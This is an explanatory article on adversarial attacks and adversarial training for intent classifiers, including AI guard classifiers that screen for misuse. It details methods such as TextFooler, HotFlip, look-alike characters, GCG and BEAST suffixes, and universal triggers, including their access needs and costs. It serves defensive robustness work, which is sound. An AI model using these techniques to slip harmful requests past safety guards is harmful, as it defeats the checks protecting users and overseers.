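# Adversarial training of language models for intent classification

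## Intent classifiers, adversarial samples and adversarial training

An intent classifier is a language model that reads a message and assigns it to one of a fixed set of purposes. An automated assistant needs one to identify what a customer wants before it can block a card or move money. AI companies use the same kind of model to filter out attempts at misuse. Classifiers that do well on ordinary messages often do much worse on messages reworded to mislead them. Adversarial training is meant to narrow that gap. Developers produce misleading messages, label them correctly, and train the model on them.

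One of the two examples used throughout is a bank assistant. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, 2020) introduced Banking77, a set of 13,083 customer-service queries sorted into 77 intents. Some of these intents are very similar, such as "failed top-up", for money that never arrived, and "reverted top-up", for money that arrived and then vanished. Few customers have any reason to deceive a bank assistant, so adversarial samples serve mostly as a stress test here.

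CLINC150 and HWU64 often appear alongside Banking77. CLINC150, from *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019), has 150 intents in ten domains and 23,700 short queries, 1,200 of which fit none of the intents. HWU64, from *Benchmarking Natural Language Understanding Services for building Conversational Agents* (2019), has 25,716 requests to a home-assistant robot under 64 intents. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) still uses Banking77 and CLINC150 as test sets.

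The other running example is a guard classifier, an intent classifier that labels messages to or from an AI system as harmful or harmless. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the guard screens user messages and the AI system's replies, and returns a yes-or-no decision with a risk category. Some guards work in several steps. *GLiGuard* (2026) uses fixed rules to combine separate predictions about the type of harm and about any trick in the wording. Kaushik et al. (2026) point out in *HaloGuard 1.0* that a guard that misses harmful requests gives no safety, and one that blocks harmless requests may be too restrictive to use. The false-positive rate measures this over-blocking as the share of harmless messages that the classifier flags.

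### How a language model becomes a classifier

A language model normally ends in a layer that scores every entry in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next word. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) replaced that layer with a classification head, a much smaller layer with one output per label. They then trained the model on 20,000 labelled examples for each task.

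The rest of the model turns a message $x$ into an embedding $h$, the list of numbers by which it represents the text. The head computes one score per intent from $h$, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_y \cdot h + b_y)}{\sum_{k} \exp(w_k \cdot h + b_k)}$$

Here $w_y$ and $b_y$ are the head's parameters for intent $y$, and the sum runs over the intents, 77 of them for the bank. The classifier outputs the intent with the highest probability. Training lowers the loss $-\log p(y \mid x)$, which is large when the model gives the correct intent a small probability. Casanueva and colleagues built such a classifier from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The classifier reached 93.66% accuracy on Banking77 with all the training data and 83.42% with ten examples per intent.

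Developers can also prompt a model for the label without further training, which requires no training data and lets them add an intent by adding a line of text. In *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), the prompt for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct defines an unsafe answer and requires one word, SAFE or UNSAFE, on the first line. However, Chen, Yang and Hayou (2026), in *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs*, note that such calls are hard to calibrate, so developers may not get a reliable probability along with the label. When they used Qwen3-8B to sort maths problems into seven subfields, a trained head averaged about 79% across the subfields and a plain prompt about 59%. A bank that has to distinguish dozens of similar intents faces much the same problem.

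### Adversarial samples

An adversarial sample is an input altered to make the classifier err without changing the input's true label. Ivgi and Berant (2021) define this formally in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*. Let $S(x)$ be the set of allowed, label-preserving variants of a message $x$ with true label $y$, and suppose the classifier $A$ classifies $x$ correctly, so $A(x) = y$. Any $x'$ in $S(x)$ with $A(x') \neq y$ is an adversarial sample.

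An adversarial edit must leave the message's correct label unchanged. If the edit changes what the customer is asking for, the classifier should change its answer, and training on the edited message with its old label teaches the classifier a mistake. Researchers often have to assume that the label still holds. Howe and colleagues could guarantee this by construction for two of their tasks, and they checked a random sample by hand for the others.

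Intent classifiers are easy to mislead. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) tested RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on Banking77 messages that GPT-4o had altered using keywords from a different intent. Accuracy fell from 92.63% to 70.29%. Some edits added keywords, which left the original request unchanged. Others replaced the original keywords and may have changed the message's true intent, which could explain part of the drop.

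Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite whole messages, disguising maths problems as programming tasks while keeping them recognisable to a human reader. They did not tune the rewrites against any particular classifier. A head trained on the features of Qwen3-32B labelled 87% of the original problems as maths. That fell to about 12% when the rewriting only added programming vocabulary, and to less than 1% when it also changed the structure of the problem. GPT-5, prompted for the label, scored 98% on both of these rewrites. On the heaviest disguise, which presented the problem as a bug report, the head scored zero and GPT-5 scored 64%. The difference cannot be attributed to prompting, because GPT-5 is also a much more capable model than Qwen3-32B. However, GPT-5's scores suggest that the milder rewrites were still plainly maths.

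Research on adversarial samples developed around images, and text is a harder case. An image is a grid of numbers, so an attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small to see, and the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) shows which way to shift each one. Words are discrete, so there is no point halfway between "card" and "cart". Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, also observe that there is no systematic way to guarantee that an edit to a text raises the loss.

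The other difficulty is that changing a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning, whereas a photograph of a cat is still recognisable after its pixels change by one per cent. If "I lost my card" becomes "I found my card", the correct intent changes from reporting a loss to reconnecting an existing card. Automatic attacks make such changes in meaning by mistake. Ivgi and Berant found that TextFooler, an earlier word-swapping attack, had replaced "compelling" with "unconvincing" in a film review and counted the result as the same opinion.

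### The threat model

A classifier's robustness depends on the threat model, which specifies the attacks the classifier must withstand. In its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge.

An attacker can try to make a guard classifier label a harmful message harmless or reject an innocent one. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* studies the second kind of attack in systems that handle images as well as text. Defending against one kind can make the other easier, because a guard that becomes more likely to flag odd wording will also flag more harmless messages that are oddly worded.

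The set $S(x)$ defines what the attacker may change. The attacker might misspell words, replace them with synonyms, append a string of meaningless characters or recast the whole request as role-play. Attacks that work by the same mechanism form an attack family. A training set that contains many families has wide strategy coverage, even if it has few wordings of each. A classifier's success against one family is weak evidence that it will resist another, so evaluators also use held-out attacks, which they exclude from training.

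Small edits to real messages fairly represent what could go wrong for the bank assistant, but they are too easy a test for a guard. Someone attacking a guard writes the entire message and doesn't have to keep it close to any original, as long as the harmful request is still there.

The attacker's knowledge of the model is equally important. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only send messages and see the answers. Howe and colleagues used both kinds of attack. Their strongest, a white-box method called GCG, appends ten tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses gradients to find promising replacements for them one at a time. Their simplest black-box attack tries one random set of ten tokens after another. An attacker who cannot even query the target can build an attack on a similar model and hope that it also works on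 the target.

The last factor is the number of tries an attacker gets. Ivgi and Berant allowed 2,000 calls to the classifier per message when they tested their models. A service that suspends accounts after a few strange messages would permit far fewer, while someone running an open-weight guard on their own computer can make as many as they can pay for. Howe and colleagues found that attack success rose smoothly as attackers used more computation, so a success rate means little unless the amount of computation is also reported. The hardest attacker to defend against is an adaptive one, who knows the defence or queries it and revises the attack in response.

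### Attack success rate and accuracy under attack

Suppose the bank assistant receives 100 test messages and classifies 95 correctly. Its clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy on unedited messages, is 95%. An attacker then edits the messages, causing the assistant to misclassify 38 of those 95.

The attack success rate is the share of messages classified correctly before the attack that the classifier gets wrong after it, here 38 out of 95, or 40%. Accuracy under attack is the share of all messages that the classifier still gets right, here 57 out of 100. It equals clean accuracy times one minus the attack success rate, or 0.95 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.57.

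The success rate leaves out the five original errors because, as Howe and colleagues explain, including them would make it unclear whether a mistake came from weak robustness or from a model that was never good at the task. Altinisik and colleagues instead divide successful attacks by the total number of samples, which would turn the 40% into 38%, so success rates are directly comparable only between papers that use the same denominator.

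A low attack success rate doesn't by itself show that a classifier is good, either. Suppose a second classifier gets only 70 of the 100 messages right, and the attack makes it misclassify 14 of those. Its attack success rate is 20%, half that of the first classifier. But its accuracy under attack is slightly worse, at 56%, and it misclassifies 30 messages instead of five when there is no attack.

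### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for the parameters that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, working on images, put an attacker inside the average. For text, their objective becomes

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D} \left[ \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \right]$$

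where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $D$ for the distribution from which messages and their labels come, and $L$ for the loss. The inner maximum is the attack: among all allowed versions of a message, find the one on which the model does worst. The outer minimum is the training: choose the parameters that keep this worst-case loss as low as possible on average.

If a classifier gives a message's true label a probability of 0.9, and gives it 0.7 and 0.4 for two allowed rewordings, the losses in natural logarithms are 0.11, 0.36 and 0.92. Ordinary training minimizes the loss on the original message, which is already small, while adversarial training minimizes the largest of the three losses, 0.92.

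This formulation is attractive because it comes with a guarantee. If the worst-case loss on a message is below log 2, about 0.69, the true label keeps more than half of the probability under every allowed change, so no allowed attack on that message can succeed. The guarantee covers only the changes in $S(x)$, so a model that is perfectly robust to synonyms may still misclassify a misspelled message.

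The inner maximum is usually impossible to compute because a message has too many versions to try. Altinisik and colleagues note that a message of $m$ words with $n$ substitutes for each has $(n+1)^m$ versions. Banking77 messages average 12 words, so three substitutes per word give almost 17 million versions. For the film reviews in IMDB, a standard benchmark for judging whether a text is favourable, Ivgi and Berant estimated about 10<sup>64</sup> versions, even after strict filtering and a cap on how many words could change. But on single-sentence reviews of about nine words, the same filter left an average of only 28 versions, few enough to try them all. If the attacker may paraphrase freely, there is no fixed list of versions to try.

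In practice, adversarial samples are found by search. For images, Mądry and colleagues restarted a gradient search from 100,000 random points around the same picture and kept reaching nearly the same loss, which is decent evidence that such methods could not find much worse samples. The evidence is weaker for text. A common method is greedy search, which changes one word, keeps the substitute that hurts the classifier most, and then moves on to another word. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) proves that greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible result, but only for two classes of neural network. In general, a good first swap can lead the search away from the combination that would have worked. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that a message is safe, and measured accuracy under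 attack is an upper bound on the true figure.

The worst version of a message depends on $\theta$, which changes during training. Static augmentation does not account for this change, because developers attack a trained model only once, add the resulting samples to the training data, and retrain. Adversarial training in the fuller sense keeps attacking the model as it changes. Ivgi and Berant attacked the model at every training step and filled half of each batch with the resulting samples. Howe and colleagues worked in rounds, each time attacking the current model to make 200 new samples, adding these to a growing pool, and training on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data.

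Ivgi and Berant compared static and regenerated adversarial samples on sentiment analysis and question answering, but not on intent classification. On IMDB, accuracy under attack was 41.2% without any defence, 54.3% with static augmentation and 78.9% with regenerated samples. Clean accuracy did not fall. Training took about 60 times as long as the baseline with static augmentation and 270 times as long with regeneration. However, the IMDB reviews are about 240 words long, which gives an attacker many words to change. On single-sentence reviews, the undefended model kept 80.5% accuracy under attack, compared with 84.6% for static augmentation and 85.3% for regeneration. Bank queries are much closer to that length, so regeneration may protect an intent classifier from simple synonym swaps only slightly better than static augmentation, despite the longer training.

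## Making adversarial samples by editing existing messages

The simplest way to make an adversarial sample is to change a small part of a labeled message. If the edit doesn't change what the sender wants, the old label still applies and nobody has to label the message again. An attacker can edit the letters, the codes that stand for them, whole words, or the text around the message.

### Character edits

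*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin et al., 2018) presented DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells the words a classifier relies on most. To find them, it replaces each word in turn with a placeholder for "unknown word" and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. It then misspells the words that caused the largest drops by swapping two neighbouring letters, or by replacing, deleting or inserting one. "Computer" might become "comptuer" or "compter". Finding the words takes about one classifier call per word, and the attacker needs to see only the probabilities.

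Many classifiers of that time looked up each word in a fixed dictionary, so they treated a misspelled word as unknown even though a human reader would still recognise it. With its best scoring method and up to 30 edits per text, DeepWordBug lowered a word-based network's accuracy at spotting spam emails from 96.4% to 25.8%. Across eight datasets it removed 68% of that network's accuracy on average, while misspelling randomly chosen words removed only 7%. The kind of misspelling made little difference. A network that read single characters instead of words was less vulnerable but still lost 48% of its accuracy.

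BERT and its successors split words that aren't in their vocabulary into shorter pieces that are, so a typo in "card" gives the model a few odd fragments instead of the whole word.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used gradients to choose the edit itself. Their classifier represents each character as a list of zeros with a single one, whose position shows which letter it is. Replacing letter $a$ with letter $b$ at position $i$ moves the one from $a$'s place to $b$'s, and the gradient gives an estimate of what this does to the loss $L$:

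$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

A message of 60 letters has 60 × 25 = 1,500 possible single-letter replacements, and testing them all would take 1,500 runs of the classifier. HotFlip ranks them all after one forward run and one backward run, which computes the gradient. To combine several replacements, it uses beam search, which keeps a few promising partly edited messages at each step instead of only the best one.

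On news articles sorted into four topics, HotFlip fooled a character-based classifier more than 90% of the time, even when success required the classifier to be 90% confident in its wrong answer. When success required only 50% confidence, HotFlip changed about 4% of the characters on average. The changes had little effect on human readers, whose median accuracy at naming the topic fell from 87.5% to 85.7%. One reason is that HotFlip rejects any character change that produces another word in the vocabulary, such as "lost" becoming "cost".

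HotFlip needs the target model's parameters and starts from scratch on every text. *White-to-Black* (2019) addressed both problems by training a second model on HotFlip's output to imitate the attack without computing gradients.

### Encoding-level edits

A computer stores each character as a number, and two characters with different numbers, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а", can look the same on a screen. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), a study of how GPT models process source code, describes four edits that make the text a person sees differ from the text a model receives. An attacker can replace letters with look-alikes (homoglyphs), insert invisible characters, add backspace characters that remove their neighbours from the display, or add a control character that reverses the displayed order of text.

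These edits cause errors before the model processes the text. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), which attacked fact-checking systems, explains that the altered characters are missing from the model's vocabulary, so the software that splits text into tokens produces an "unknown" marker or the wrong word pieces. Its attack searched for the edits that most lowered the correct label's score, and often chose names and main verbs. An attacker can also skip the search and alter letters at random. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) points out that swapping letters for similar-looking ones requires no knowledge of the language, so it works across languages and tasks.

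Ordinary software often passes look-alike letters and invisible characters along unchanged. Both arrived intact on Android phones and iPhones in the tests in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026). *Invisible Threats* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which invisible characters caused errors in Google Translate's translations.

Look-alike letters and invisible characters are probably the easiest edits in this section to undo. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for character codes, publishes lists of look-alikes that a service can use to convert odd letters back before classifying the message. The service can also delete most invisible characters. The rules need care because Persian spelling uses an invisible character to keep letters from joining, and some customers normally write in Cyrillic. Still, a developer would normally clean the input first and use training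 samples for whatever the cleaning misses.

### Word substitution

A spell-checker can repair many misspellings, but it leaves a correctly spelled synonym unchanged. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the best-known early attack that swaps words. TextFooler needs the classifier's probabilities but not its parameters.

Suppose a customer writes "My replacement card never arrived". The bank assistant assigns the correct intent, "card arrival", a probability of 0.90. (All the figures in this example are invented.) TextFooler first ranks the words by deleting each one and measuring how far the probability of the correct intent $y$ falls:

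$$I_i = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the message without its $i$-th word. If deleting that word changes the predicted intent, TextFooler adds the rise in the new intent's probability to the score.

| Deleted word | Probability of "card arrival" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| My | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| replacement | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| card | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| never | 0.66 | 0.24 |
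| arrived | 0.48 | 0.42 |

"Card" scores low because many of the bank's intents involve cards. TextFooler then drops common function words from the list, here "my" and "never", since replacing them tends to break the grammar. That leaves "arrived", "replacement" and "card", in that order.

For "arrived" it collects up to 50 words whose embeddings lie close to that of the original. The embeddings come from a model built specifically to place synonyms together. Say the list is "came", "landed", "happened" and "arrival". Two filters follow:

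- **Part of speech.** "Arrival" is a noun, so it goes.
- **Sentence similarity.** A separate model compares the whole edited message with the original. "My replacement card never happened" scores too low, so "happened" goes as well.

TextFooler now runs the classifier on the two remaining candidates. With "came", the probability of "card arrival" is 0.81, and with "landed" it is 0.58. Neither changes the predicted intent, so TextFooler keeps "landed", which gives the lower probability, and moves on to "replacement".

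This time, the candidates that pass the filters are "substitute" and "spare". The classifier gives "My substitute card never landed" 0.35 for "card arrival" and 0.41 for "getting a spare card", which is an error. It gets "My spare card never landed" wrong by a wider margin, with 0.22 for "card arrival" and 0.60 for "getting a spare card". When several candidates succeed, TextFooler picks the one closest in meaning to the original, even if another causes a larger error. It returns the version with "substitute" and stops, without changing "card". The attack took ten calls to the classifier: one for the original message, five for the deletions and four for the candidates.

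Real attacks test more candidates. On film reviews of about 20 words, TextFooler called the model 166 times per review on average and replaced 17% of the words, which cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. Much of that drop comes from the ranking step. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

The filters limit how many samples an attack can find. Without the sentence-similarity check, BERT's accuracy fell further, to 6.2%, but more of the replacements were poor. Ebrahimi and colleagues, by contrast, applied strict rules when they adapted HotFlip to swap whole words, and allowed at most two swaps. They obtained 41 samples from an entire test set, or 2% of the reviews the classifier had labelled correctly.

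The direction of the error also matters. In a test on news articles, Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a classifier label real news as fake, but much harder to make it label fake news as real. A guard classifier may well be easier to fool in one direction too, so a single attack success rate for both kinds of error could hide the one that matters more.

Later attacks refined each step. *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) reports an attack that lowers model accuracy more than TextFooler does and makes at least 30% fewer grammatical errors, though some of its replacements were still not synonyms. A2T, which needs less computation and was designed for use during training, ranks words with a gradient instead of deleting them one at a time. *OutFlip* (2021) applies HotFlip's word swaps to intent detection to make examples that fit none of the intents.

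*A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers* (Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2021) tests several attacks on a RoBERTa model that sorts requests of about nine words into six intents. The model's accuracy fell from 89% to 70% under DeepWordBug and to 80% under HotFlip. It fell to 78% under TextBugger, another character attack, and to 74% under PWWS, which takes synonyms from a dictionary.

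These losses are far smaller than BERT's on film reviews, probably in part because short requests give an attacker few words to change, but the attacks and their settings also differed. Some of the synonyms were very strange. For example, PWWS turned a request to call a cab to the airport into a request to "visit a cabriolet".

### Keywords from another intent

An attacker can add words that point to a wrong intent instead of disguising the words that point to the right one. Spammers were doing this before modern language models existed. Gao and colleagues describe the "good word" attack, which pads a spam message with words typical of ordinary mail. They also note that the attack is limited because a message with enough good words in it may no longer be spam.

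*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* creates keyword tests by editing messages from Banking77, HWU64 and CLINC150. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored the words in each training message by how much the probability of the correct intent changed when words were missing. Adding up these scores gave a list of keywords for each intent. Each intent was then randomly assigned one, two or three "adversarial" intents, depending on the dataset, and GPT-4o edited the test messages in two ways. Keyword addition inserted one or two keywords from an adversarial intent into the message. Keyword replacement swapped the original keywords for those of an adversarial intent while keeping the sentence structure.

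The classifier was RoBERTa-Base, trained on five examples per intent for all three datasets and on the full training data for Banking77 only.

| Dataset | Training data | Accuracy on original messages | Accuracy on edited messages | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HWU64 | 5 per intent | 75.6% | 62.4% | 13.2 |
| CLINC150 | 5 per intent | 88.0% | 71.7% | 16.3 |
| Banking77 | 5 per intent | 74.0% | 53.8% | 20.2 |
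| Banking77 | all | 92.6% | 70.3% | 22.3 |

Accuracy falls most on Banking77, as one would expect from a dataset with so many intents that share vocabulary. Adding ordinary training data raised accuracy on both kinds of message but did not narrow the gap between them.

Part of each loss in accuracy may not be error, because replacing keywords can change a message's true intent. GPT-4o's instructions were to make sure that the edited message belonged to the new intent. The paper reports a single accuracy for both kinds of edit, so the more trustworthy figure, for keyword addition alone, is not available.

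Training RoBERTa to rely on particular words, without any adversarial samples, raised its accuracy on the edited Banking77 messages from 70.3% to 85.0%. However, the training method and the test used the same keyword scores, which may have given the method an advantage.

### Strings of tokens found by search

The remaining attacks leave the message unchanged and append a string of tokens to it. The original label is likely to remain correct, because the customer's request is still there word for word. Howe and colleagues ran three such attacks on classifiers.

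GCG, short for greedy coordinate gradient, comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). There it targeted chat models and looked for a suffix that made the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing to a harmful request. To attack a classifier, Howe and colleagues had it look for a suffix that makes the wrong label likely. It starts from ten arbitrary tokens and repeats four steps:

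1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the suffix, which gives a HotFlip-style estimate of how much each token in the vocabulary would help at each position.
2. Shortlist the 256 most promising tokens for each position.
3. Draw 128 single-token swaps from the shortlists and run the classifier on each.
4. Keep the best swap and start again.

The third step is necessary because the gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, and replacing one token with another is a large change. The estimate is good enough to shortlist replacements but not to choose the best one.

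BEAST uses beam search to build its suffix from left to right. It keeps seven unfinished suffixes, extends each with seven possible next tokens, runs the classifier on all 49 results and keeps the best seven. After 25 rounds the suffix is 25 tokens long. A small language model proposes the tokens, so the text tends to be more natural than GCG's. BEAST needs the classifier's probabilities but not its gradients.

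The random-token attack draws ten new tokens on every try, without using the results of failed tries. It needs even less information from the model, so an attacker who sees only the final label can still use it.

With the settings Howe and colleagues used for spam detection, the three attacks test almost the same number of suffixes. GCG tests 10 × 128 = 1,280, BEAST tests 25 × 49 = 1,225, and the random attack tests up to 1,280. GCG's ten gradient computations add little, since a backward run takes only about twice as much computation as a forward one. GCG is demanding because it requires access to the model's gradients, not because of the computation.

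GCG's suffixes are gibberish, and Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) note in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* that existing defences detect them easily. One such defence measures perplexity, or how improbable a language model finds the text. BEAST got past a perplexity filter when Howe and colleagues tried it on a random sample of texts, so a filter alone won't stop every appended string.

All three attacks search separately for each message. An attacker can instead look for a universal trigger, a single phrase that works on nearly every message. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, put three-word triggers in front of favourable film reviews. A sentiment classifier's accuracy on these reviews fell from 91% to 9% with a trigger found using gradients and to 11% with one found by random search. The triggers were strings of insults such as "sucks lifeless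 lifeless", so a human reader might also hesitate over the label. But universal triggers are still worrying for a defender, because anyone can copy a trigger once it has been found.

### Choosing among the recipes

The attacks differ most in what information the attacker needs to see. The resource use listed below is per message and excludes training any helper model.

| Attack | What the attacker must see | Typical cost |
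|---|---|---|
| Random typos or look-alike letters | Nothing | No calls to the classifier |
| Keyword addition or replacement | Nothing, but must know or guess the intents | One call to a language model |
| DeepWordBug | Probabilities | About one call per word |
| TextFooler | Probabilities | 60 calls for 8 words, 166 for 20 |
| HotFlip | Gradients | One forward and one backward run per flip, times the number of versions kept |
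| Random tokens | The final label | Up to 1,280 calls |
| BEAST | Probabilities | About 1,225 calls |
| GCG | Gradients | About 1,280 calls and ten gradients |

A developer owns the model and can use every attack in the table. An outsider trying to fool the bank assistant has far fewer options, because the assistant returns an answer or an action, not 77 probabilities. The outsider can still try typos, look-alikes, borrowed keywords, or many conspicuous random attempts. Anyone who downloads an open-weight guard model can use the same attacks as its developer.

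An outsider could also attack a similar model and reuse the samples against the real target. How well this works seems to depend on the kind of edit. Misspellings that Gao and colleagues made against one network cut the accuracy of closely related networks from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. But when Jin and colleagues made synonym swaps against BERT on long film reviews, two other classifiers still labelled about 85% of the edited reviews correctly. A misspelling hides a word from any model that relies on the same kind of dictionary. Synonym swaps probably work less well on other models because they exploit a quirk of the model they were made against.

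For training, the main weakness of all these recipes is their lack of variety. DeepWordBug can generate thousands of misspellings, and its output is diverse by a simple count. In the intent data of Fursov and colleagues, the number of distinct word pairs per word rose from 0.34 to 0.46 after the attack. Yet a small network trained to tell edited messages from originals scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.86 for PWWS and 0.59 for HotFlip, which made smaller changes.

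A classifier trained on thousands of such samples may learn to recognise the recipe. Running the same search for longer doesn't help much, and even different searches can produce similar results: the random search of Arockiaraj and colleagues produced "pointless sooooo lifeless", which is nearly what the gradient-based search had found. Developers can cover more strategies by mixing recipes than by making more samples with one. But even all the recipes together don't change the basic form of a request, for example by recasting a harmful request as role-play or a maths problem as a bug report.

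## Making adversarial samples with language models and human writers

Edits keep most of the original message. A language model or a person can instead write a new message with the same intent, changing the structure, tone and genre together. This yields samples that word swaps can't produce, but the writer is also more likely to change the intent by accident.

### Back-translation and paraphrase models

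Back-translation uses machine translation to translate a message into another language and back. "My replacement card never arrived" might return from German as "I still have not received my new card". The second translation rarely reverses the first exactly, so the wording changes but the meaning usually stays the same, and each intermediate language can produce another version. But the developer has little control over the result. A short, common request may come back unchanged, and a term such as "top-up" may come back as something no customer would write.

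A paraphrase model does the same within one language. It learns from pairs of sentences with the same meaning, many of which come from machine translation. SCPN, from 2018, also takes a sentence structure as input and rewrites the message to fit it. StyleAdv, from 2021, rewrites the message in one of five styles. In *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, Kassem and Saad (2024) had three people judge samples that these two methods made from film reviews. Only 52% of SCPN's samples and 32% of StyleAdv's still expressed the original opinion, though the test covered just over 30 samples from each.

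Ordinary paraphrase models generate text without using the classifier, so much of their output isn't adversarial. The developer has to run every paraphrase through the classifier and keep the ones it misclassifies.

### Prompted rewriting

Developers can now skip the special training and prompt a general-purpose model. In *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification*, Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2023) had ChatGPT paraphrase customers' questions about banking, a task crowd workers had done in an earlier study. They used ten intents with three example sentences each and asked for five paraphrases at a time. In some rounds, they also listed words to avoid, to force more variety.

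One of the researchers read every paraphrase and found that all of them kept the original intent. ChatGPT used 1,218 different words, compared with the crowd workers' 946, and its sentence structures varied more. Its paraphrases cost about 50 cents in total, while the workers' cost about $500. The choice of model mattered a lot at the time, because Falcon-40B, an open model, sometimes answered the customer's question instead of rephrasing it. After removing duplicates, the researchers still had to throw out about a quarter of Falcon-40B's paraphrases.

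ChatGPT's paraphrases were cleaner than real messages, with no slang, bad grammar, or swaps between a name and its abbreviation, such as "New York" and "NY". About 5% were oddly formal, including one that used "an institution mainly dedicated to handling money matters" in place of "bank". A classifier trained only on such text would have few examples of how hurried customers write.

Cegin and colleagues describe the resulting classifiers as robust, but they measured accuracy only on ordinary messages, not on messages meant to fool the classifiers. BERT trained on ChatGPT's paraphrases beat BERT trained on the crowd workers' by 8 points on a set of airline queries, and did better or about equally well on four other datasets.

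A prompt can also ask a language model to disguise the intent of a text. Chen and colleagues used this approach to rewrite maths problems at three levels of disguise. To check that each level was harder than the last, they had GPT-5-Nano label the rewrites, and its accuracy fell from 93% to 64% to 34%. However, accuracy also falls when a rewrite destroys the original intent, so this check cannot distinguish such rewrites from good disguises. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) automates more of the work by having language models collaborate on text that fools another model prompted to act as a classifier.

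The evidence that training on plain paraphrases makes a model more robust is weak, and it comes from outside intent classification. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) took models that score texts and trained them to give each text and its paraphrase similar scores. They then counted how many rounds of typos and word shuffling an attacker needed to push a bad text to the top. For two search models, the average number of rounds fell slightly, from 63 to 62 and from 122 to 114. For a model that rates chatbot answers, it rose from 98 to 128. None of the attacks in the study used paraphrasing, so training on paraphrases may still protect a model against other paraphrases. Developers still use the method, and *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) trains its detector partly on paraphrases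 from a language model.

### Amazon's generator for a voice assistant

Before prompting became practical, developers had to train a generator for the purpose. Le, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-supervised Adversarial Text Generation based on Seq2Seq models*, built one at Amazon to attack the intent classifier of a voice assistant. Their raw material was unlabelled requests from real customers, which a company like Amazon has in large quantities. The method has five steps:

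1. Run the classifier on the unlabelled requests and record its predictions as provisional labels, known as pseudo-labels.
2. Compute an embedding of each request, and pair the request with its closest neighbours among those with a different pseudo-label.
3. Pass each pair to a paraphrase detector, a second model trained to judge whether two requests have the same intent and mention the same names and things. Keep only the pairs it accepts.
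4. Train T5, a sequence-to-sequence model (one that takes in a text and writes out another), to turn one request in each pair into the other.
5. Give T5 a new request and have it write many variants. Keep those that change the classifier's prediction and pass the detector, then return the one closest to the original.

If the classifier gives different labels to two requests with the same intent, at least one label must be wrong. The third step therefore finds probable mistakes without human labelling, and T5 learns from errors the classifier already makes on real messages.

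In one example, T5 turned "add this song to blues roots" into "add this tune to my blues playlist", which the classifier mislabeled as a request to play music. Another rewrite changed "rate this textbook a zero" to "give this textbook a three". The meaning is different, but the label is still correct because both are requests to rate a book. Rewrites for an intent classifier can change such details because only the purpose of the message has to stay the same.

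Le and colleagues compared their generator with four editing attacks, including DeepWordBug and TextFooler. They used German and French customer data and two public sets of assistant commands, SNIPS and MASSIVE. The table shows how often the generator fooled the classifier, and how often it did so with a message that the detector accepted as a paraphrase.

| Dataset | Generator, all samples | Generator, accepted paraphrases only | Best editing attack, accepted paraphrases only |
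|---|---|---|---|
| German customer data | 61.9% | 46.7% | 27.6% |
| French customer data | 86.4% | 45.1% | 30.5% |
| SNIPS | 90.4% | 12.0% | 65.7% |
| MASSIVE | 84.7% | 84.1% | 69.5% |

The generator does better on three of the four datasets. On SNIPS, the detector rejected most of the generator's successes, so a 90% success rate can mean very little without a paraphrase check. The comparison also somewhat favours the generator, because the detector that judged the samples had also selected T5's training data. The detector may also reject too many samples with typos. On the German data, it cut DeepWordBug's success rate from 92% to 28%, although a misspelled request usually keeps the same intent.

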